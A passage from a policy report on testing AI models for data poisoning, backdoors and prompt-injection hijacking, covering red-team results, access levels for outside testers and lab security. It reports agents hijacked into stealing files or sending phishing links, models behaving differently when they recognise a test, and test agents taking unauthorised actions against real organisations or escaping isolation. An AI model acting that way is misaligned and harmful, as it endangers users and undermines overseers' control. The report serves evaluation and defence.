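This is strong evidence against relying on filters that inspect content, but it doesn't show that a stranger could do the same by posting on the web. The researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, and in most experiments every example was poisoned. Success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned rather than the number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. The models also learned a preference, which is much less dangerous than a habit of sabotaging software.

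The most likely attacker would be an insider or a supplier who controlled much of a dataset. Sherman's supplier checks would help against such an attacker, as would Banerjee and Aarne's records of which model wrote each example, because neither depends on the poisoned data looking suspicious.

Testing the finished models helped in some cases. When the researchers asked a model directly about its favourite things, a judge model flagged something odd in every evaluation of the simple attack and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records, checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

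### The reply from advocates of testing

Prevention is mainly up to developers, and many people who need assurance are not developers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to recover a backdoor's trigger, is designed for an auditor who has a model's weights but neither its training data nor a clean version for comparison. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. Someone who downloads a free model is often in this position. A signature would confirm who published the file, but it gives little assurance if the publisher is the suspected attacker.

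Measures to prevent poisoning also need testing. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to routinely put known poison through their filters, because if a filter suddenly misses a planted sample, an intruder may have tampered with it. But samples made by the developer's own staff test the filter only against the kinds of poison those staff thought of. An outside laboratory could supply samples that the filter's designers had never seen.

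The two approaches also make each other more useful. If testers find that a coding model writes insecure software for one company, the developer can search its records for training examples that mention that company. Banerjee and Aarne consider this easier than searching for every possible kind of poison. Signed checkpoints would let testers examine the model at several stages of training. If a backdoor appeared between two checkpoints, the developer could first search the data used between them, and perhaps resume training from the earlier one.

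Comparing checkpoints could mislead investigators, however. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poison was in the pretraining data, but the backdoor rarely worked until clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation. Investigators who compared the checkpoints would have blamed the fine-tuning data. They would need records from all of training, and tests that put each checkpoint into a form where a backdoor could be detected.

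Access controls, signatures and basic records are the sensible place for a developer to start, because they use mostly familiar engineering and also protect against theft and accidents. The case for putting filters ahead of testing is weaker, because attackers can adapt to both and nobody has shown that either works reliably on a frontier model. A buyer who can't see the training records has to rely on testing the finished model and limiting what it can do. Hu and colleagues favour such limits even for developers, because nobody can guarantee clean data and a backdoored agent must still run a command that a monitor could block.

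## Can a laboratory measure how easily an AI agent is manipulated?

Testing whether outsiders can manipulate an agent is easier than searching its weights for a backdoor, because the testers write the hostile content themselves and can watch how the agent responds. They can measure how often a particular set of attacks works. But a buyer wants to know how the agent would handle attacks that nobody has written yet, and no test measures that directly.

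### How testers build a test

Most tests put the agent in a simulated workplace. AgentDojo, a free software test bed from researchers at ETH Zurich, has four, covering office work, travel, the messaging service Slack and banking. Each has simulated tools, such as an inbox or a payment system. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, for example summarising the day's emails, and hides a hostile instruction in something the agent will read while doing it. The agent counts as hijacked if it carries out that instruction.

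Testers should also score how well the agent does its legitimate task. An agent that refused to open any email would resist every attack sent by email, but it would also fail any task that requires reading email.

A program can usually determine from the agent's actions whether an attack worked, for example by checking whether the agent sent a file to the attacker's address. Judging whether the user would have noticed is harder, so some tests have a language model read the agent's final reply and score how well it conceals what happened.

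### New attacks and repeated attempts

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs in the test bed and adding more serious attacks. In these attacks, the agent frequently followed hidden instructions to run a program from an untrusted address, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a phishing link to everyone the user was meeting.

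AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks for practice and holding out others for the test. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-out tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's office.

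That model is now obsolete, so the percentages don't apply to current agents. The jump from 11% to 81% still shows that an agent can score well simply because the attacks are old.

CAISI also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate across five hijacking tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was easy and very damaging, while large-scale data theft worked less often but would do great harm. The average doesn't show these differences, so a laboratory should report each task separately.

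### What the percentages mean

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that resists 95% of attacks is therefore a poor choice for an inbox that strangers can write to as often as they like.

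Real attempts are not independent, though. By this formula, CAISI's 57% should have risen to almost 100% after 25 attempts. It reached only 80% because the average combined easy targets, where an attack succeeded within a few attempts, with others where all 25 failed. A laboratory should therefore measure the result of repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from single attempts.

A test in which every attack fails can only put an upper limit on the true success rate. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 independent attempts, chosen at random from a large collection of attacks, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the laboratory could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.3%. To lower that limit to 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

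But attackers choose their attacks deliberately. If one in a million possible attacks works, a laboratory that tries 1,000 at random has a 99.9% chance of missing every working attack. Someone who studies the agent and improves each attempt may find one much sooner, and can then use it against many customers. The 0.3% limit applies to attacks chosen the way the laboratory chose them, so it is of little use to a customer judging the risk from a determined attacker.

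### Results from more recent models

One way to approximate a determined attacker is to hold a competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one held by the security firm Gray Swan with help from CAISI, AISI and several developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as shopping or health services; in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots.

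In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to go unnoticed by the user. In one, a spoofed marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

Participants hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates stayed roughly constant throughout, so participants were probably far from running out of working attacks.

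The rules gave some unrealistic help to attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That claim is too strong, because a well-funded team with months to prepare might find attacks that the participants missed.

The rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, after seeing how the agent had responded. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. A laboratory could defensibly report either figure, but it would mislead readers if it didn't say which one it was using.

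Anthropic's 2026 figures, as reported by VentureBeat and in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, show both rapid improvement and large differences between settings:

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
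| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

A company that read only the coding result for Opus 4.6 would think the problem was solved and miss the model's serious weakness when it operated a computer through its screen.

Opus 5, released in July 2026, also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, this result would only show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of such scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so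 resistance to injected instructions is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse malicious requests from users.

### False information without hidden instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent with false information alone, as the journalist's hot-dog page misled chatbots. A test that checks only whether an agent obeys hidden commands would miss this kind of poisoning.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied how easily an attacker can manipulate security agents, which look up public write-ups of software flaws before deciding how to investigate a system. They wrote false but plausible write-ups, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. In some tests they gave one directly to the agent, and in others the agent had to find it in a library of 8,651 documents. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the false write-up.

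The targets were 11 practice hacking challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. For the real vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous, widely documented flaws. It accepted all seven claims about the runtime behavior of recently discovered flaws, which it could not check from the material it had. It rejected the remaining claim, about the database Redis, because it had enough knowledge of the software. An earlier model had accepted that claim. Agents that accepted false claims dismissed real flaws, pursued nonexistent ones, or investigated the right flaw in the wrong way.

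Park and colleagues attribute this to what an agent can verify. Agents nearly always rejected claims they could check against code they could see, and nearly always accepted claims about running software they could not observe. Claims that only a model with enough background knowledge could reject fell in between. A laboratory could use this to design harder tests, since a test with only checkable falsehoods would overstate an agent's resistance to manipulation.

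The explanation fits the results suspiciously well, partly because Park and colleagues classified the real vulnerabilities while looking at which claims the agent had accepted. In some tests, they also removed correct write-ups from the library, so the agent had none to compare with the false one. That is realistic only for newly discovered flaws.

Telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't reduced acceptance from 100% to about zero in five challenges. In those challenges, the agent could rely on the source code instead. With a new flaw and no code to read, the same instruction might make the agent more cautious but would not give it the right answer.

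Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, ran a similar test on research agents. They took public data on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and falsified it to make two versions per subject that supported opposite conclusions. They put these in private repositories on data-sharing sites so that nobody else would download them, and made the repositories look public to the agents.

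The researchers asked three agents ordinary research questions that mentioned no dataset. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The combinations of three agents, five subjects, two versions of the false data and three wordings of each question made 90 conditions, and the researchers ran each one five times, for 450 runs in total.

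The agents downloaded the false data in 84% of runs and reported the false findings without a caveat in 49.6%. Gemini reported them without a caveat most often (62.0%), followed by Claude (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). The agents identified a problem with the data in only 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to honest error.

A longer question that asked for critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61.3% to 26.7%. Part of the improvement came from agents not downloading the false data, and they did not become reliably better at detecting it. A laboratory that reported only the success rate might have mistaken a change in which data the agents found for better judgement.

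In a second set of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues tested defences. They had the agents check each dataset for credible citations, genuine users, odd statistics, conflicts with related data and signs of deliberate manipulation. In 150 runs with these checks, the agents added a caveat to every false finding they reported, but they still used the false data in 40% of those runs.

This is encouraging, but the 150 runs used only ten falsified datasets. The researchers deliberately used simple, low-effort methods to falsify them, and nobody redesigned them to pass the checks. CAISI's experience suggests that the next step should be to give the forgers a copy of the checks and see whether the defence still works.

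### What scores can compare

A laboratory can rank agents fairly if it gives each one the same tasks, attackers, number of attempts and settings. Gray Swan's competition came reasonably close. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputations would not influence participants, and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. But participants chose where to spend their time, and the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences probably don't explain the seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models, but they might explain a gap as small as the one between 2.0% and 2.6%.

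The choice of attacks matters as much. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was rare. A laboratory should therefore develop its attacks on the most resistant agent it can get. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models. A small laboratory that relied on this public set would give all of those commercial models a perfect score. CAISI and AISI received the full collection, which gives them an advantage over private laboratories.

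Comparing scores across different products makes little sense. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, which a laboratory should attack with material about banking. It also warns that a success rate from one testing session may not recur in the next. The product around the model also affects the results, as the effect of safeguards on Opus 4.6 shows. A customer needs results for the version it will install, with the same permissions and filters.

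Models may also behave differently in a simulated workplace if they recognise it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this influence a real choice, in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. These audits covered general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed what the model did. A laboratory could investigate this by running the same attack in an obvious simulation and in a copy of a real office system.

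### How quickly scores age

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection test. Opus 5 beat that result the following month. An old score can therefore understate how well new models resist prompt injection, and because attackers improve too, it can also overstate how well the tested model would resist it now.

Gray Swan has responded by continuing to hold competitions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, further rounds took place in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, whose results should be more informative about finished products.

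A test becomes outdated faster when its results are shared with developers. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave participating developers the successful attacks on their own models. This helps them fix weaknesses, but if they train a model on those attacks, its later score on the same attacks will partly reflect memory. A laboratory can delay this by keeping some of its attacks secret and replacing them regularly. Its reports should also give the date, the exact version of the product and the number of attempts, so that customers can see when a result is out of date.

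### Proposals for common tests

Laboratories could compare results more easily if they shared software. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a free framework they could use. A researcher writes a security test as a separate module, and AVISE connects it to the target system, runs it, evaluates the responses and writes a report. Because a model can respond differently each time, the user can set how many times to repeat a test. Researchers can add modules for new kinds of attack without rebuilding the rest of the framework.

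The demonstration used 25 jailbreak attempts spread over several turns of conversation, and all nine models tested were vulnerable to some extent. This shows that the software works, but not that AVISE can measure resistance to prompt injection, because none of the attempts involved hijacking an agent.

Automated judging can also greatly overstate the success rate when attacks rarely work. The language model that decided whether each jailbreak had worked was right 92% of the time, which is good enough to find badly protected models. But if attackers hijacked an agent in 0.5% of attempts, and the judge misread 8% of both failed and successful attacks, it would report a success rate of about 8.4%. About 19 in 20 of those reported successes would be the judge's mistakes. For very resistant agents, laboratories need programs that check what the agent did, or people who review every apparent success.

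Shared software does not specify how skilled the attackers should be or how long they should try. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance.

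These rankings are expert opinion, and some authors would profit from them. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits and helped design the study. The paper discloses this fully, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The recommendation is still sensible, because a claim that a system withstood attack means very little unless readers know who attacked it and for how long.

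### Why the National Cyber Security Centre doubts there is a cure

Better tests would measure the problem more accurately, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can eliminate it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

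A language model does not separate its developer's instructions from a stranger's email. It receives both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to prioritize their own instructions, or mark outside text as untrusted, but neither method guarantees that the model will ignore a command in an email. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI said much the same that month, according to The Decoder.

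The later results for Opus 5 show that developers can make these attacks much rarer, but they don't refute his argument, which is about the lack of a guarantee. If one hostile message in 100,000 worked, an attacker who sent a million would still succeed about ten times. That would be acceptable for some uses, but he writes that a language model may be the wrong tool for others.

David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. One rule he likes is that an agent reading a message should have no more power than the person who sent it, so an agent could not make payments while reading email from strangers.

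A laboratory can get a fairly clear answer about such limits, as it can about the permission checks in Russia's draft. The tester can assume that some attack works, order the agent to make a forbidden payment and see whether the software blocks it. The result should also stay valid longer than a resistance score, because a cleverly worded email does not change which payments the software allows. But permissions would not have helped in the experiments with false data, where the agents did nothing forbidden and still reported the wrong conclusion.

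## What access a laboratory needs, and whether it can be kept secure

A laboratory can use the same interface as customers to test how an agent handles hostile emails. But to search for a backdoor, or to check that nobody has swapped the weights, its staff need information that developers normally keep secret. Sharing more of this information allows the tests to reveal more, but also increases what a thief could steal from the laboratory.

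### Levels of access

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a study of this problem, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers send prompts and read the answers. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's workings and the ability to fine-tune it. The highest covers the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents. When testing for tampering, it makes sense to treat access to the weights and access to the training data separately, because they reveal different things.

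The public interface is enough for most tests of manipulation and for detecting broad political bias. But testers will probably miss a backdoor unless they can guess its trigger. If the trigger is a string of ten random lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a laboratory that tried a million a day would need about 390,000 years to try them all. Packing 1,000 strings into each prompt would cut that to about 390 years, if the trigger still worked among the others. A company's name would be much easier to guess. Testers also can't tell which weights are behind the interface, so someone could swap the model between tests without their knowing.

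With a deeper interface, the developer still runs the model but shows testers more information, such as the probability of each possible next token. Suppose a phrase raises the probability of a malicious command from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Testers who only read answers would see the command about once in 1,000 attempts, while those who can look up its probability would notice the change on the first attempt, provided they knew which command to check. The developer can also switch off its filters, so that testers learn whether the model resisted an attack or a filter blocked it.

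Testers who have the model's weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the probability of a bad output, and use this to search for a trigger step by step. They can also compare the model's internal activity on different inputs and check its fingerprint against that of the approved version. These methods can still miss a backdoor, and the weights do not show who planted it.

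To trace how a model was compromised, testers need the training data and records. If they suspect a trigger, they can search the data for it, trace the documents containing it to a source and find out who approved a change to the filters. They would still struggle to find poisoned data that looks harmless, like the answers in Draganov and colleagues' experiments. Records are little help if an executive who ordered a backdoor could falsify them.

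| Access | Useful for finding | Likely to miss | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Prompt injection, belief in false information, broad political bias | Backdoors with unusual triggers, model swaps | Someone trains a rival model on the answers |
| Deeper interface | The same, plus rare outputs and weaknesses that filters hide | Most unusual triggers, model swaps | Easier copying, misuse of a version without filters |
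| Weights | Some backdoors, differences from the approved version | Well-hidden backdoors, the source of the poison | Permanent loss of the model to a thief |
| Training data and records | Suspicious sources, unauthorised changes, the cause of a known backdoor | Poison that looks harmless, falsified records | Exposure of training methods, filters and private data |

### Is black-box testing enough?

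The best-known argument for deeper access is Stephen Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Hurel and colleagues draw on it to describe two problems with black-box testing. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. They can also misjudge why a model gave a particular answer, because they don't know how the developer built it.

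A coding model might write insecure software for only one government ministry. A black-box tester might blame the ministry's old programming languages, which the model handles badly. The tester could check by putting the ministry's name into other requests, but would first have to suspect the name. A tester with the weights could look for parts of the prompt that had an unusually large effect on the answer, and one with the training data could search it for the ministry's name. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that a rigorous audit may need white-box access together with information about the training process and the safety filters.

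The paper's argument for white-box access is stronger for tampering than for dangerous capabilities. If a tester gets a model to design a working cyberattack, that demonstrates the capability, whatever the level of access. But failing to find a backdoor shows very little, and black-box access leaves most of the possible triggers untried. White-box access improves the search without making it sufficient, though the paper's title could mislead people into thinking it does.

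Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside testers may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under human control. Apollo would benefit from the access it asks for, but its concern applies directly to secret loyalties, because a model with a secret loyalty could behave well whenever it recognised a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures.

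### Why developers refuse

Developers worry most about theft, and a stolen model can't be recalled. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta, which sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023. Somebody then put the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Less sensitive material can also help an attacker. One of Anthropic's contractors left open a folder with guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning. There is no evidence that anyone misused it, but such guidance could help an attacker choose which sites to poison. Developers also fear that outsiders will reverse-engineer their methods or tamper with the model during a test. The industry has no common standard for granting access, so each company negotiates its own terms and tends to be cautious.

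A company may also refuse deeper access because testers would be more likely to find something embarrassing, and security is a convenient excuse. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company is more worried about security or embarrassment.

Hurel and colleagues tried to make the security argument more specific. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies, testing organisations and cybersecurity. They then rated how much each type of access would contribute to each type of harm. Some of the ratings were:

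| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the weights and internal activity | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the weights or internal activity | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

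Every type of access carried some risk, and they rated permission to change a model the most dangerous. But testers who fine-tune a model would normally work on a separate copy, which cannot affect customers unless the developer puts it into service. The remaining danger is that someone steals a copy after testers have removed its safeguards.

Training data has a medium rating for tampering because someone who knows how a developer collects and filters data can design poisoned data that passes the filters. A laboratory that inspects the filters could make poisoning easier if its notes leaked. This is a good reason to let only a few testers read the developer's records of collection and filtering, and to keep those records on the developer's premises.

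The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents cited did not involve outside testing, so the study gives little idea of how often testers leak anything. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The study also leaves out government regulators, who may have better protection than a small company but attract more capable spies.

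Their recommendations are still sensible. Testers should request only the access a particular test needs, and developers should make permissions expire automatically. The industry should agree on what the levels of access mean and share information about incidents. A laboratory that followed the first recommendation would not ask for model weights to test prompt injection, so developers would have one less reason to refuse access.

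### What governments have now

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their frontier models before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the new tests would determine whether the models' advanced capabilities posed cybersecurity risks. An interagency task force would let officials from across the government take part, including in classified settings.

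The announced purpose of the agreements was to find out what the models could do, and the announcement did not mention poisoning or tampering. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would need to define and publish what it was testing for. NIST later removed its press release about the agreements. It is not publicly clear whether the renegotiated terms with OpenAI and Anthropic cover tampering.

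CAISI has a mandate to look for backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries. It can examine many leading Chinese models without anybody's permission because their weights are downloadable. Its agreements also give it early access to American models, but for a different purpose, and it has not announced a programme that uses this access to search for tampering.

The voluntary federal framework of August 2026 does not fill this gap, because it tests only models' hacking skills. Stanciuc reports that officials were discussing next steps after finishing it. President Trump also announced a voluntary safety pact with AI companies in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), but a voluntary pact gives the government no power to demand a model.

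The UK has more testing experience but no more legal power. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but points out that it relies on developers' goodwill. The announced subjects of AISI's May 2026 partnership with Microsoft are high-risk capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI, and do not include tampering either.

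Voluntary access also turned out to depend on Washington. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times. In the meantime, AISI could presumably have tested the released models as an ordinary customer, but without the deeper access it needs for its more difficult work.

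The European Union has gone further on paper. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to internal parts of the model and versions without safeguards. The code does not define "sufficient" or "appropriate", so a company and a laboratory could interpret these terms very differently.

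None of these arrangements gives a commercial laboratory the access that a government has. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders, and the American executive order deals with access for governments. Independent laboratories like those Russia proposes would have to negotiate access with each developer, unless a law or a large customer required the developer to cooperate.

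### Why a laboratory becomes a target

Each additional copy of a model gives thieves another chance. Suppose a developer and three laboratories each hold the weights, and each has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

A thief would also choose the least secure of the four. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups but not the best state hackers. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. A laboratory with similar defences would give a foreign intelligence service roughly twice as many opportunities.

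A national laboratory might hold models from several companies, along with classified test questions and a list of attacks that work on each model. A successful break-in there would give a spy far more than one at any single company. This is the best reason for CAISI+ to keep its most sensitive work in an isolated SL5 core, even if a developer has only SL3 protection and a spy could steal the same weights from it.

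Disconnecting the core from outside networks removes the easiest way to steal something remotely. It does not stop a bribed employee, a hidden device in a delivered computer or someone who carries data out on a portable drive. The security plan therefore has to cover staff, suppliers and the building as well as the network.

Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the most capable states' top-priority operations. Nevo, who worked on RAND's original security scale, suggests that the Defense or Energy Department start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do pretraining. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

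The pilot sites would suit a testing laboratory, since most of its work involves running and examining models. They could also house a model that officials found to be critical only after its developer had trained it. Nevo doubts that companies will build this level of security on their own. Heavy spending on security would put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors, and a backdoor that a foreign state saved for wartime would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

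A laboratory has an advantage over a developer because it does not serve millions of customers. It needs to send out little except its findings, so it can use a much slower outgoing connection. Copying a 10-terabyte file of model weights out of the laboratory would take a little over two hours at 10 gigabits per second, but about two and a half years at one megabit per second. A thief could compress the file, but the transfer would still take long enough that somebody would have a good chance of noticing. Nevo includes limits on the speed of outgoing data among the controls that interfaces to model weights might need.

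### AISI's incident and the response

A laboratory also has to protect the outside world from what it is testing. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, counts 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

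The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. This was common practice in the field. But nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, and errors in some of the instructions made the task harder than intended. General security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days.

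AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved, and that in several cases only the vigilance of people outside the laboratory prevented a worse result. To its credit, it disclosed the incident openly. It also planned an independent review by METR, another organisation that evaluates models.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Staff had tightened the controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and changed how they design tests and test environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped, and AISI described this as the first phase of the work.

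The models in that test ran in configurations that were not commercially available, but there was no suggestion that anyone had tampered with them. A laboratory that looks for tampering would have to run models it suspects are compromised. A backdoor in one of them could use an open internet connection to alert the attacker or send data out. The laboratory should therefore start with no internet access and add as little as possible.

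Tests of agents are less realistic without live internet access, since agents normally use live websites and services. But a copied or simulated internet is good enough for many purposes. AISI has measured unsanctioned behaviour by GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where no real person was at risk.

The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on its cybersecurity website on 12 November 2026. The guidance advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to give it as few permissions as possible, to use login details that expire quickly, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

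That last warning matters most for a model suspected of tampering, because somebody may have altered its safeguards. The guidance covers tests of cyber capabilities and does not explain how to handle poisoned models, but the same precautions would work for them. A laboratory could ignore the guidance unless a contract or an accreditation body required compliance.

### Where to run the tests

The laboratory can host the model itself, send its testers to the developer, or have them work remotely in a protected environment.

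| Arrangement | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory hosts the model | The developer can't watch the tests or change the model during them | Another copy to steal, high security costs |
| Testers work at the developer's site | No extra copy leaves, access to training records and engineers | The developer controls the computers and may see secret tests |
| Testers work remotely | No extra copy leaves, easier for small laboratories to use | Stolen login details, limits on white-box work, reliance on someone else's software |

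Hosting a copy of the model gives a laboratory the most independence. Its staff can use classified material, run any analysis they like and keep their test inputs from the developer. They would still have to check that their copy's fingerprint matches that of the model in use.

Working at the developer's site avoids making an extra copy of the weights, and is probably the best way to inspect training data, which is enormous and very sensitive. But the developer could learn which triggers the laboratory tries and prepare its next model for them. The developer's site is also not necessarily safer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got past controls intended to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

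Remote testing is the most practical choice for a commercial laboratory with many clients. The weights would stay on protected computers while testers ran approved programs and received only the results. Some processors have a secure area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and they can produce evidence of which software is running there. In principle, this would let the developer hide its weights from the testers and the testers hide their triggers from the developer. Nevo still lists this technology as needing more research for AI, so a laboratory shouldn't yet depend on it to stop the most capable attackers.

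Remote work makes logging difficult. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and testers review records of test sessions, which helps catch thieves, but complete records would also show the developer every secret test. A third party could hold the detailed logs and open them only after an alarm, while the developer monitored the amount of data going in and out. The developer and testers would need to agree on this before the first test.

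The type of access should depend on what the laboratory is looking for. Remote access is enough for prompt injection tests and many permission tests. If the laboratory is searching for a backdoor planted by an outsider, it could work at the developer's site, since the developer also wants to find the backdoor. If the suspects include the developer's management, the laboratory should host the model, and someone outside management's control should copy it from the servers that customers use.

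## What test results can decide in standards and procurement

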